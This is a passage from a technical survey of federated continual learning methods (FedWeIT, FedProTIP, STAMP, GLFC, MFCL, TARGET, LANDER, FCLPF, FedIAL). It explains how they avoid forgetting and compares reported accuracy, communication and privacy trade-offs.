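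FedCurv applies the idea of EWC across clients. Shoham and colleagues proposed it in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2019) for clients that have different data but share one task. Each client sends its weights together with their Fisher information, and the other clients add a penalty to their losses for changing the weights that matter to that client. In the 50-task test, FedCurv reached 72.4%, better than FedProx but below EWC without cooperation between clients.

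The extra information also takes up bandwidth. *Acceleration of Federated Learning with Alleviated Forgetting in Local Training* (2022) puts FedCurv's communication at 2.5 times that of FedAvg, whereas Yoon and colleagues list the same amount for FedCurv as for FedProx, probably because they leave out the Fisher information.

Averaging hurt some methods but barely affected APD, an earlier method by Yoon and others, which scored 81.4% alone and 81.2% with averaging. APD splits a network into weights that all tasks share and a few extra weights for each task. FedWeIT starts from the same split.

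### Three sources for every weight

When client c works on task t, FedWeIT builds each weight of its network from three terms:

θ = B × m + A + Σ α_j A_j, summed over tasks j that other clients have learned

- **B × m** is the shared part. B starts each round from the server's average, and m is a mask that the client learns for this task. Most of the mask's values are zero, which switches off shared weights the task does not need.
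- **A** holds weights for this task alone. It covers whatever the shared part misses, and it is so sparse that it takes only 2% to 3% of the memory of a full network.
- **Σ α_j A_j** borrows task weights from other clients. The client learns the attention values α_j on its own data, so it can give a related task a large value and an unrelated one a value near zero.

Suppose that for one weight B is 0.50, m is 1 and A is 0.08. For the same weight, another hospital's pneumonia task has a value of 0.20, and a third hospital's kidney task has −0.30. If the client has learned attention values of 0.6 and 0.1 for these two tasks, the weight it uses is 0.50 × 1 + 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.30) = 0.67.

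The client learns all these parts together by minimising

L(θ; task t) + λ₁ (|m| + |A|) + λ₂ Σ (ΔB × m_i + ΔA_i)², summed over its earlier tasks i

The first term is the usual loss on the current task. The λ₁ term penalizes nonzero mask values and task weights, which keeps both sparse. The λ₂ term guards against forgetting. ΔB is the change in the shared weight since the last task, and ΔA_i is the change in the weight for old task i.

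If the shared weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the total weight for an old task whose mask is 1 also falls by 0.10. The client can offset this by raising that task's own weight by 0.10, which makes the term zero. It therefore keeps correcting the weights for old tasks without their data.

Training on one task runs as follows:

1. The server sends each client the averaged shared weights and a random sample of the task weights it has stored from other clients.
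2. The client trains on its own data and returns only the masked shared weights, B × m.
3. The server averages these and sends the result back. In the main tests this happens 20 times per task.
4. When the task ends, the client sends its new task weights once, and the server stores them for others to borrow.

Clients can switch tasks at different times. When Yoon and colleagues let tasks take different numbers of rounds, accuracy stayed almost the same.

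The sparse weights reduce communication. Five copies of the small network total 61 MB, so sending all of them 20 times takes 1.22 GB per task. FedWeIT's clients send about 30% of the shared weights each round and 3% of a network once, which adds up to 0.37 GB. The saving is much smaller when the server sends weights back (1.07 GB instead of 1.22 GB), probably because the average contains every weight that at least one client kept.

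### Five clients and a hundred clients

The second test, overlapped CIFAR-100, divides the 100 classes into 20 tasks of five related classes. Each client draws ten of the 20 tasks, so clients often share a task, but they hold different images for it. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average forgetting in percentage points for five clients. The last column gives the total amount the clients send to the server for each task.

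| Method | 50 tasks: accuracy | Forgetting | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Forgetting | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, each client alone | 74.2 | 10 | 44.3 | 13 | – |
| APD, each client alone | 81.4 | 2 | 50.8 | 2 | – |
| FedProx | 68.0 | 17 | 39.0 | 13 | 1.22 GB |
| FedProx with EWC | 68.3 | 12 | 41.5 | 13 | 1.22 GB |
| FedCurv | 72.4 | 13 | 40.4 | 15 | 1.22 GB |
| FedProx with APD | 81.2 | 1 | 52.2 | 2 | 1.22 GB |
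| FedWeIT | 84.1 | 0 | 55.2 | 1 | 0.37 GB |
| Separate model for each task | 85.8 | – | 57.2 | – | – |

Most of FedWeIT's gain over FedProx comes from giving every task its own weights, which APD already does without federation. Cooperation adds 2.7 points to APD's score on the 50 tasks and 4.3 on CIFAR-100, where clients have more to learn from each other. A separate network for each task scores about 2 points higher than FedWeIT but takes 610 MB, compared with FedWeIT's 75 to 78 MB.

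The comparison with separate training changed with 100 clients on CIFAR-100, where FedWeIT scored 39.6% and separate models 33.0%. FedProx with APD scored 32.6%, FedCurv 29.1% and FedProx 24.1%. Each client now had far fewer images, so a model trained from scratch on its data alone was weak, and using what other clients had learned became worthwhile. Only 5% of clients took part in each round, so the average client exchanged shared weights about once per task.

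FedWeIT reached 84.4% accuracy on the 50 tasks. Accuracy fell to 77.9% when clients did not exchange the shared weights and to 79.2% when they did not exchange the task weights. Both scores are below the 81.4% of APD, which exchanges nothing. Without the λ₂ term, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 32 points. Removing the λ₁ term, which encourages sparsity, raised accuracy to 87.1% but increased memory use fivefold.

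The attention values mostly favored weights from related tasks. A client learning handwritten digits borrowed weights learned on house numbers and traffic signs, and one learning part of CIFAR-100 borrowed weights learned on other parts of it, although neither client had information about which dataset the borrowed weights came from.

### Task identity, storage and privacy

FedWeIT keeps a separate mask, set of task weights and attention values for each task, and its network has five outputs per task, so someone has to tell the model which task each test image belongs to. This is task-incremental learning, the easiest of the three incremental settings. For example, a radiologist could supply the task only after narrowing the diagnosis to the diseases in that task, such as pneumonia and bronchitis.

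The stored weights also grow with the number of tasks. In the 100-client test, the models were 3.3 times the size of plain ones after ten tasks per client. Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching*, reran FedWeIT on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and found that it needed 62 GB of disk space for 50 tasks and 640 GB for 500. Some of this may be due to the published code and not the method, since they found that the code's version of a small network had 172 billion weights. By their count, the design in the FedWeIT paper would need 596 million for ResNet-18, a larger, common image network that normally has about 12 million.

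Yoon and colleagues ran most of their tests on images of 32 by 32 pixels with a network of 3 million weights. They also tested a larger network, ResNet-18, on the 50 tasks, where FedWeIT scored 94.9% and APD 92.4%. That test used images of the same size and gave each client at most ten tasks.

FedWeIT also has the same privacy problem as FedDrift, because other hospitals receive task weights trained on a single hospital's patients.

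### Inferring the task from the input

*Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (Cha, Chen and Vikalo, 2025) removes the need to supply the task. Its method, FedProTIP, trains one global model without storing old examples, and protects old tasks by restricting the direction in which weights can move.

A network layer multiplies its input by its weights, so its output for old tasks stays the same if the change in weights gives zero when multiplied by those tasks' inputs. Suppose a layer has weights (2, 1), and old tasks only give it inputs along the first coordinate, such as (3, 0), for which the output is 6. The new task's gradient is (4, 5). FedProTIP removes the part along the first coordinate, leaving (0, 5). A step with learning rate 0.1 then changes the weights to (2, 0.5), and the output for (3, 0) is still 6.

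In a real network the old inputs do not line up with single coordinates. After each task, every client uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in each layer's inputs. The server merges these directions into a matrix Φ and sends it back. In later tasks, clients replace each gradient g with

g − ΦΦᵀg

which is the part of g at right angles to all the protected directions. Each task protects more directions and leaves fewer free for new ones, so protecting too many makes the model worse at learning.

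FedProTIP uses the same directions to predict which task a test input belongs to. For each task, it computes a number measuring how much of the last layer's input lies along that task's directions. Each client has stored the typical pattern of these numbers for every task, and the server compares the test input's pattern with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. Suppose a scan gives (2, 6, 1) and a client's stored patterns are (8, 1, 1) for task 1 and (3, 9, 1) for task 2. The similarities are 0.44 and 0.999, so this client votes for task 2. The model then uses the outputs for the task chosen by majority vote.

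The main test divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and spread the images unevenly over five clients. FedProTIP scored 48.4% without guessing the task, 86.0% when it guessed and 86.3% when it received the true task. The best earlier method, FOT, scored 41.8% without being told the task. FOT also protects old directions, but only after the server has averaged the clients' updates.

This result depended partly on a network already trained on ImageNet. Starting from random weights reduced the score to 65.8%, though the best rival then reached only 29.4%. Guessing an input's task also gets harder as the number of tasks grows. On drawings and other artistic images split into 20 tasks, the share of correct guesses fell to 41% by the last task, and accuracy was 25.6%, compared with 22.8% without guessing. When six tasks had the same classes in different visual styles, routing inputs by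 task lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 25.3%, because a single shared classifier could learn from all the styles.

The 86.0% may also depend on how the test grouped its images. Cha and colleagues describe the guess for a single input, but they say gains are smaller at small batch sizes because few samples make the pattern noisy. If their test pooled a batch of images from one task, 86.0% overstates how well the model would do on single images arriving in mixed order.

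FedProTIP also solves a different problem from FedWeIT's. All its clients learn task 1, then all learn task 2, so the server never averages updates from unrelated tasks. FedProTIP alone would not be enough for hospitals that learn different diseases at the same time.

By default, the server sees each client's directions, which may reveal what kind of data the client holds. Cha and colleagues offer a version in which clients multiply their directions by random numbers and the server sees only the sum. It reached 85.6% accuracy when each client sent 16 MB of this information per task, and 75.4% when each sent half as much.

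### Matching gradients when tasks conflict

Nguyen and colleagues kept the unrelated sequences but made them harder by drawing tasks from such a large pool that two clients may have none in common. Their method, STAMP, also trains one global model and handles conflict by adjusting the gradients.

Two tasks conflict when the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees, so following one task's gradient harms the other. Averaging the gradients can still give an update that harms one client. For example, if one client's gradient is (3, 0) and another's is (−1, 1), the average is (1, 0.5). Its dot product with the second gradient is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so a small step that follows the average raises the second client's loss.

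STAMP finds the weighted mixture of the gradients that is least aligned with their average, and adds a correction in that direction. The correction's length is a fixed fraction κ of the average's length. In this example, the mixture is the second gradient. With κ at 0.5, which Nguyen and colleagues found to work well, the correction is about (−0.4, 0.4) and the update becomes (0.6, 0.9). Its dot products with the two gradients are 1.8 and 0.3, so a small step now lowers both losses.

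The server applies this correction across clients, and each client applies it across its own tasks. To estimate the gradients of old tasks, a client stores a small set of representative images, as few as 20 per class. STAMP therefore needs only 153 MB of disk space on ImageNet, far less than FedWeIT, but it brings back the problem of keeping users' data.

Ten clients took part in the tests, each with its own classes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

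| Test | FedAvg | FedWeIT | STAMP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes per task | 27.2 | 37.3 | 41.3 | 45.1 (LANDER) |
| CIFAR-100, 2 classes per task | 31.7 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 58.2 (FedAS) |
| ImageNet, 20 classes per task | 17.3 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 31.8 (LANDER) |
| ImageNet, 2 classes per task | 24.3 | 39.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 (FedAS) |

STAMP came second or lower on accuracy in every test, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as consistently better than earlier methods. In three of the four tests, its lead over FedWeIT was within the variation between runs. However, on CIFAR-100 it sent a third to half as much data as LANDER, which generates artificial examples of old classes. On the same dataset with two classes per task, its forgetting was 24 points, compared with 56 for FedAS, which adapts the model to each client.

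FedWeIT's forgetting was 26 points in that test but almost zero in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The cause is unclear because the two studies used different tasks, networks and code, but the near-zero forgetting evidently does not carry over to every setting.

Adjusting gradients cannot resolve a direct contradiction between clients. If two hospitals need opposite answers to the same scan, their gradients may cancel out when averaged, as with the users who disagreed about glasses. STAMP's correction is then also zero, because its length is a fraction of the average gradient's length.

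*Decentralized Dynamic Cooperation of Personalized Models for Federated Continual Learning* (2025) avoids this by giving each client its own model and using no central server. *PMF-CL* (2026) keeps a common model and looks for a *Pareto-optimal* compromise, in which no task can improve without another getting worse. It weights each client in proportion to the data that client has seen.

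## GLFC and its successors: adding new classes to one shared model

FedWeIT gives each client its own model, which needs to be told which task a test image belongs to. Neither feature suits a group of hospitals that screens for infectious diseases with one shared model. When a new disease appears, the model must distinguish among all the diseases it has learned, a problem called class-incremental learning. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended this problem to federated training and proposed a method called Global-Local Forgetting Compensation (GLFC).

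The GLFC paper gives the arrival of COVID-19 as an example. Hospitals that already share a model start collecting data on the new disease, and other hospitals join them with COVID-19 data but few records of older diseases.

### Why new classes are harder than new tasks

A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), summed over all classes j

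Training on an image raises the score of the correct class in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the class in question. If all the training images come from new classes, every image lowers the scores of the old classes.

Suppose a model knows cats and dogs and now trains on photographs of lorries. Each class has a constant that the network adds to its score for every photograph, and training adjusts these constants. The table shows how the constants change over three training steps of size 1 on one lorry photograph, and how this affects a cat photograph that began with scores of 3, 1 and 0.

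| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry photograph: scores at the start | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lorry photograph: probabilities at the start | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Change in the constants after one step | −0.67 | −0.24 | +0.91 |
| Change in the constants after three steps | −1.38 | −0.68 | +2.06 |
| Cat photograph: probabilities at the start | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Cat photograph: probabilities after three steps | 35% | 10% | 55% |

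The model now labels the cat as a lorry, although the features it extracts from the cat photograph have not changed. In task-incremental learning it would still label the photograph correctly, because its input would specify the cat-and-dog task and it would compare only the 35% for cat with the 10% for dog.

In *TARGET*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias toward the newest classes on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes. After all five tasks, a model trained with FedAvg correctly classified 82.6% of images from the fifth task, 0.05% from the fourth and none from the first three, an average of 16.5%.

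Distillation reduces the bias. Zhang and colleagues used learning without forgetting to distill from the previous global model, which raised the final average accuracy to 30.6%. Accuracy rose to 44.5% on the fourth task but only to 6.8% on the first, and it fell to 63.2% on the newest task.

Differences between clients make the results worse. With a very uneven mix of classes at each client, the final averages fell to 11.8% for FedAvg and 17.5% with distillation. Some forgetting happens even within a single task. *Federated Continual Learning for Edge-AI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the global model can lose what it learned from a client's data when that client misses a round.

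Zhang and colleagues also tried replaying stored photographs. Replaying a selection pooled from all the clients helped much more than having each client replay its own, but pooling breaks the rule that raw data stays with the client. GLFC and later methods are designed to give every client some knowledge of the classes that the others have seen in other ways.

### How GLFC trains on old and new classes

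Each GLFC client keeps 2,000 real images, choosing those whose features are closest to the average for their class. The total stays fixed, so a client that has seen ten classes keeps 200 images of each, and one that has seen 50 keeps 40.

Old classes are still heavily outnumbered in training, and GLFC responds with two changes to the loss. The first is *gradient compensation*. For each image i, the client takes 1 − p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It then multiplies the image's loss by

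(1 − p_i) / (the mean of 1 − p over the images in the same group)

where the groups are old classes and new classes. Suppose a batch has three new images with p of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two old ones with p of 0.4 and 0.2. The mean of 1 − p is 0.2 for the new group and 0.7 for the old group. The weights are therefore 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the new images, and 0.86 and 1.14 for the old ones.

The weights in each group average 1, so the formula gives more weight to the images the model classifies worst within each group but does not make up for the smaller number of old images.

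The second change is *relation distillation*. Ordinary distillation preserves the old model's outputs for the old classes. GLFC combines those outputs with the label for the new class in a single target. Suppose the old model knows cats and dogs, and wolves are the new class. For a photograph of a wolf, the old model outputs 0.1 for cat and 0.7 for dog. The usual label for cat, dog and wolf is (0, 0, 1), but GLFC trains towards (0.1, 0.7, 1). The model learns the new class while keeping the information that wolves look more like dogs than cats.

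From the second task onwards, each change contributes half of the client's loss.

Clients also have to detect new classes without being told when they arrive. A label that is new to one client may be old to another, and a drop in accuracy may only reflect which clients took part in the last round. Each client therefore measures the average entropy of the global model's predictions on its current data, which is high when the predictions are uncertain. With natural logarithms, a prediction spread evenly over ten classes has an entropy of 2.3, and one that gives a single class all the probability has an entropy of 0. If the average rises by at least 1.2 from one round to the next, the client treats its data as containing new classes, updates its store and saves the old model for distillation.

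Dong and colleagues chose the value of 1.2 by experiment. Clients must also agree on which output stands for which new class, or the server would average one client's wolf output with another's lorry output.

### The proxy server and the objection to it

Distillation works only as well as the old model it copies, and a client that has seen a few classes cannot judge which old model is best for all of them. GLFC hands this choice to a second server, the *proxy server*, which needs test images of every class. It gets them as follows:

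1. In the first round after a client detects new classes, it picks one *prototype* image for each, the one whose features lie closest to the class average.
2. The client adds random noise to the image's features and adjusts the image to match, which distorts it.
3. It passes the distorted image through a small four-layer network and computes the gradient, meaning the change in weights that would reduce the network's loss on the image. It sends only this gradient to the proxy server.
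4. The proxy server shuffles the gradients from different clients and reads each image's class from the signs in the last layer's gradient.
5. It starts from a random image and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one received, which reconstructs the distorted image.
6. It tests each round's global model on the reconstructed images and keeps the most accurate one for clients to use in distillation.

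Step 5 is the technique that attackers use to recover private images from federated updates. From the gradients it receives, the proxy server can rebuild a distorted copy of one image per new class from each client, with its label, though it does not receive the original photographs. Secure aggregation cannot hide these gradients, because the proxy server needs each one separately.

Babakniya, Fabian and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Data-Free Approach to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting in Federated Class Incremental Learning* that sharing distorted private data in this way may create further privacy problems. Yoo and Park (2024) object in *Federated Class Incremental Learning* that GLFC in effect lets clients share data, which federated learning usually assumes they don't do.

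*No One Left Behind* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) answers part of this. It assumes that a trusted third party runs the proxy server and never passes the gradients to the main server, and that each client has its own encrypted channel. An attacker who intercepted a gradient could still recover only a distorted image. The protection depends on trusting another organisation and on adding noise of a fixed size. This noise gives no formal privacy limit like the ε of differential privacy. For a rare disease, even a distorted scan and its label could be sensitive.

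### What GLFC and LGA achieved

Dong and colleagues tested GLFC on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes each. Training began with 30 clients, and ten more joined with each new task. In each round, ten clients made 20 passes over their data. Each client received a random 60% of the classes in its current task. They compared GLFC with class-incremental methods designed for one machine, which they combined with federated learning.

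*No One Left Behind* introduced a successor, LGA, and tested it the same way. LGA computes a separate mean of 1 − p for the classes of each earlier task, because the model forgets classes learned at different times at different speeds. It applies the same weights to the distillation loss. It also creates five noisy variants of each reconstructed image's features, since one image per class and client is too few to rank models reliably.

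The table shows accuracy in per cent on all the classes seen so far. The last column is the mean over all ten stages.

| Method | 10 classes | 50 classes | 100 classes | Mean of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL (stored images and distillation) | 89.0 | 50.3 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
| GeoDL, the best rival in the GLFC paper | 87.0 | 60.7 | 46.3 | 61.5 |
| GLFC without the proxy server | 88.0 | 62.0 | 45.7 | 64.6 |
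| GLFC | 90.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 66.9 |
| LGA without the proxy server | 88.5 | 70.7 | 59.7 | 71.2 |
| LGA | 89.6 | 72.9 | 62.9 | 73.5 |

GLFC's mean of 66.9% is higher than its 50.0% after the last task because the mean includes the early stages, when the model chooses among only a few classes.

On CIFAR-100, the proxy server added only 2.3 points to the mean accuracy of both GLFC and LGA. LGA without it still beat GLFC with it, so a group of hospitals worried about privacy could leave it out and lose little accuracy. Across LGA's tests, though, the loss ranged from 0.9 to 8.8 points, and it was largest on TinyImageNet, a set of 200 classes of small photographs, with five tasks.

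Replacing GLFC's relation distillation with iCaRL's distillation lowered mean accuracy by only 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, but from 57.0% to 47.3% on 100 classes from ImageNet. Removing gradient compensation lowered it by about 2 points in each test. The GLFC paper lists a mean of 60.1% on CIFAR-100 without gradient compensation, but the ten scores beside that figure average 64.7%.

The stores in these tests were large enough that thirty clients, with room for 2,000 images each, could hold 60,000 images, more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-100's training set. When Dong and colleagues reduced the store from 2,000 images to 500 in a test with five tasks, GLFC's mean fell from 58.1% to 50.9%. *No One Left Behind* gives GLFC 68.3% with five tasks and the full store, about 10 points above the 58.1% in the other test, and the cause of the difference is unclear.

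### MFCL: replay from a generator trained on the server

Some organisations may not keep old data at all, clients that leave take their stored data with them, and new clients have no old data. MFCL, a method by Babakniya and colleagues, replaces stored images with artificial ones. The server trains a *generator*, a network that turns random numbers into images, without using any data from clients.

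The server can do this because the global model contains information about the classes it has learned. If the model classifies an artificial image as a cat with confidence, the image must have some of the features by which the model recognises cats. The method runs as follows for each task:

1. The server adds outputs for the new classes to the global model.
2. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Once per task, it also sends the generator and the final model from the previous task.
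3. The clients train on their new images and on artificial images of old classes, which they produce with the generator.
4. The server averages the results with FedAvg.
5. After the last round, the server freezes the global model and trains the generator against it, starting from the previous generator. Clients use the new generator in the next task.

The first task has no old classes, so its clients train on their own images alone. In step 5, the server trains the generator to minimise

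L_label + w₁ L_diversity + w₂ L_statistics + w₃ L_smoothness

The generator receives a list of random numbers, and the position of the largest determines which class the image should show. *L_label* is high if the global model puts the image in another class. *L_diversity* is high if a batch of images covers only a few classes. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar, so *L_smoothness* is high if an image differs a lot from a blurred copy of itself.

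*L_statistics* uses the averages and spreads that many networks record inside their layers while training on real images. It is high if the artificial images produce different averages and spreads. Without this term, mean accuracy fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, and without the diversity term it fell to 38.4%.

Clients cannot simply add the artificial images to their training data. When Babakniya and colleagues tried this, mean accuracy was 25.7%, barely above FedAvg's 22.3%. A network can learn to separate old classes from new ones by noticing which images are artificial, and that skill is useless on real test images. MFCL therefore gives each client a loss with three parts:

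- **New classes among themselves.** For real images, the softmax includes only the outputs of the new classes. Training on a lorry then cannot lower the cat score directly, which removes the bias in the example above.
- **Old against new.** The client freezes the layers that extract features and trains only the last layer on real and artificial images together. The last layer learns to choose among all the classes, but the features cannot adapt to signs that an image is artificial.
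- **Feature distillation.** The client penalises changes in the features since the last task, and weights them by how much the old classifier relied on each feature.

The third part is the squared difference between W f_new and W f_old, where f is the list of features and W holds the old classifier's weights. If an old class has a weight of 2 on one feature and 0.1 on another, moving the first feature by 0.5 gives a penalty of (2 × 0.5)² = 1, whereas moving the second by 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.0025. The network can therefore reuse features that mattered little for old classes to learn new ones.

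The first part had the largest effect. With all classes in the softmax for new images, mean accuracy fell from 45.0% to 26.8% and average forgetting rose from 28 to 72 points.

These results come from CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. A model that could train on all past data reached 67.1%. FedCIL, an earlier method in which clients train their own generators, reached 26.8%. In later tasks, its clients needed about 24.5 seconds per round, compared with 3.7 for MFCL and 1.2 for FedAvg. MFCL's server spent about 330 seconds per task on the generator.

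Babakniya and colleagues argue that MFCL adds no privacy risk beyond that of FedAvg, since the server trains the generator using only the global model, which every client already receives. The method also works with secure aggregation because it never needs an individual client's update. However, the recorded statistics the generator relies on come from clients' data, and some privacy defences keep these statistics from the server. MFCL can run without them, but loses accuracy.

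The generator can reproduce only what the global model has retained. If the model loses some information about a class during one task, the artificial images of that class get worse for the next. MFCL's accuracy on all classes seen so far fell from 71.5% after the first task to 33.3% after the tenth.

### TARGET and LANDER

TARGET, by Zhang and colleagues, follows the same plan with two main changes. While training the generator, the server also trains a *student*, a second network that learns to copy the global model from the artificial images. The generator scores better for images on which the student and the global model disagree. These images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes and are more informative about the global model than obvious examples.

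The other change is that clients receive generated images instead of the generator. They distil the previous model's outputs on these images while learning the new classes from real ones. A parameter α sets the weight given to distillation. In a test with two tasks of 50 classes, α = 3 gave 28% accuracy on the old classes and 62% on the new ones, while α = 25 gave 66% on the old and 29% on the new. The best average, 51.9%, came at α = 15, with 58% on the old classes and 45% on the new.

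Artificial images are less useful than real ones. TARGET needed about 2,000 artificial images to do as well as iCaRL did with 1,000 stored photographs, and it could not match iCaRL when iCaRL stored 2,000. TARGET's accuracy rose as the number of artificial images grew to 8,000 but hardly improved beyond that.

LANDER also starts from TARGET's plan, but it changes how clients train as well. Tran, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Enhanced Data-free Approach for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that earlier methods get poor images because the global model's features for a class are scattered. They give every class a fixed anchor. For dogs, this is the list of numbers that a pretrained language model produces for "A photo of a dog". Clients train their features to lie near the anchor, using the loss

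max(0, d² − r)

where d is the distance from the features to the anchor and r is 0.015. An image with d² = 0.010 costs nothing, and one with d² = 0.025 costs 0.010. Without this free zone, a client with few dog photographs could place them all exactly on the anchor and lose the differences between them. The generator then starts from the anchors instead of random numbers, and its images must also have features close to them.

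The table gives final average accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100. In the last column, each client has an uneven mix of classes.

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 5 tasks, uneven clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | 16.1 | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| FedWeIT | 28.5 | 20.4 | 24.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 30.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| TARGET | 36.3 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| LANDER | 52.6 | 40.2 | 48.2 |

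These scores come after the last task, so they cannot be compared with the means over all stages for GLFC and MFCL.

Little of LANDER's gain comes from the meaning of the text. When Tran and colleagues replaced each class name with its number, as in "a photo of a 57", accuracy with five tasks fell only from 52.6% to 50.1%. An older, simpler text model did almost as well as the one they chose. Most of the gain seems to come from giving all clients the same fixed points to organise their features around, so the method is also usable when classes have no meaningful names.

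LANDER's lead over TARGET was much smaller on TinyImageNet, where it scored 30.3% and TARGET 26.3%. Its advantage in forgetting on CIFAR-100 is uncertain. With five tasks and evenly mixed clients, Tran and colleagues reported 18 points of forgetting for LANDER and 32 for TARGET, but Zhang and colleagues reported only 22 for TARGET in the same test.

Researchers are still working on generated replay for clients whose data differ (*When Generator Replay Degrades*, 2026) and on alternatives to it (*Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, 2026).

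### Generating features instead of images

Yoo and Park's FCLPF does not generate images. Clients train the whole network only on the first task. The server then freezes the layers that extract features, and in later tasks clients train and exchange only the last layer. For ResNet-18 with 100 classes, that layer has about 51,000 weights, less than 1% of the network.

FCLPF also uses prototypes, but these are average feature vectors, not images as in GLFC. Each client averages the features of its images of a class. The server combines these averages in proportion to the clients' numbers of images, and sends the result to everyone. When new classes arrive, each client creates *pseudo-features* for an old class as follows:

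1. It finds the new class whose prototype is most similar to the old class's prototype.
2. It subtracts the new class's prototype from the old one's.
3. It keeps only the part of this difference that lies along the main directions in which the prototypes vary, which it finds with principal component analysis.
4. It adds the result to the features of each of its real images of the new class.

Suppose the old class is cats, with a prototype of (4, 1), and the new classes are foxes, at (3, 2), and lorries, at (0, 5). Foxes are closer to cats, and the cat prototype minus the fox prototype is (1, −1). If step 3 leaves this difference unchanged, adding it to a fox photograph's features, (3.2, 1.7), gives a pseudo-cat at (4.2, 0.7). The last layer can now train on cats and foxes together, so training no longer only lowers the cat score.

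The pseudo-cats vary around their average exactly as the client's foxes vary around theirs, but real cats may vary differently. A client also needs images of a suitable new class to produce pseudo-cats.

Yoo and Park compared the method with FedAvg, FedProx and MFCL. On CIFAR-100, the model first learned 50 classes and then the rest in steps. The table gives mean accuracy over the stages and average forgetting, both in per cent.

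| Later steps | FCLPF: accuracy | FCLPF: forgetting | MFCL: accuracy | MFCL: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps of 10 classes | 51.9 | 9.6 | 47.7 | 20.5 |
| 10 steps of 5 classes | 51.1 | 10.4 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| 20 steps of 3 classes (after 40 at the start) | 49.3 | 10.9 | 37.1 | 43.7 |

FCLPF's lead over MFCL grew with the number of steps, because MFCL retrains its features and generator at each step and errors can build up. FCLPF's frozen layers avoid this. On TinyImageNet with five steps, FCLPF reached 37.6% and MFCL 27.7%.

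The test favours frozen features because its first task contains 40 or 50 of the 100 classes, so the network learns from many classes before its features are frozen. In Babakniya and colleagues' test, the first task had only ten classes. Features learned from ten classes would probably work less well for the other 90, and FCLPF could not improve them later. Yoo and Park also left LANDER out of the comparison. They list training the feature layers alongside the pseudo-features as future work.

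An average feature vector still reveals some information, though less than a gradient from which a server can rebuild an image. A hospital with only one patient who has a rare disease would send that patient's features unaveraged. The counts that the server uses as weights would also show which diseases each hospital sees. Unlike GLFC's proxy server, this server could use secure aggregation to hide both the features and the counts, because it needs only their totals across all clients for each class.

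## FedIAL: freezing a pretrained model and solving for the classifier

FCLPF freezes its feature layers after the first task, so a small first task leaves it with poor features. Clients can avoid this by starting from a backbone pretrained on a large public collection of photographs, freezing it before their first task, and learning only the last layer. Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues present FedIAL in *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (November 2026). Instead of training the last layer over repeated rounds, FedIAL computes it directly from summaries that each client sends once per task.

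### Summaries that add up

Suppose the frozen backbone turns each input into a single number x, and the last layer multiplies x by a weight W to predict y. The least-squares W minimizes the sum of (Wx − y)² over all examples, which gives W = Σxy / Σx². Client A holds the (x, y) examples (1, 1) and (2, 3), and client B holds (3, 5).

| | Examples | Σx² | Σxy | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.400 |
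| Client B | 1 | 9 | 15 | 1.667 |
| Sums added | 3 | 14 | 22 | 1.571 |

Adding the clients' sums gives 22/14 = 1.571, exactly the answer from pooling all three examples. Averaging the clients' own weights by number of examples gives (2 × 1.400 + 1.667) / 3 = 1.489. That average gives B's example half the influence of A's two, although B's example, at x = 3, determines the slope more precisely than A's two together (the sum of x² is 9 for B and 5 for A).

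With many features and classes, the solution is

W = (G + λI)⁻¹ M, where G = Σ x xᵀ and M = Σ x yᵀ

x is an image's list of features, and y has a 1 for the image's class and 0 for every other class. λ is a small positive number that stops the weights from growing very large, though it was 0 in the example. Each client computes G and M on its own data, and the server adds up the clients' G tables and, separately, their M tables. For ResNet-18, which produces 512 features, G is a 512 by 512 table, and M has one column of 512 numbers per class.

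The sums also add up over time. If a third client joins a month later with the example (1, 2), the totals become 15 and 24 and the weight becomes 1.6, the same as if all four examples had been there from the start. The order of the tasks therefore makes no difference to the classifier. Accuracy on old classes can still fall, because each new class is another possible wrong answer. Matching the result of training on all the data at once also requires the backbone to stay the same, since each client computes G and M from the features the backbone produces at that time.

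*Enhancing Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Spatial-Temporal Statistics Aggregation* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced STSA, a method built on these sums. Its clients train the backbone together on the first task and then freeze it. The argument for freezing is that a backbone learns general parts, so one that has learned wheels and metal frames from cars can represent bicycles later.

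### Negative examples for new classes

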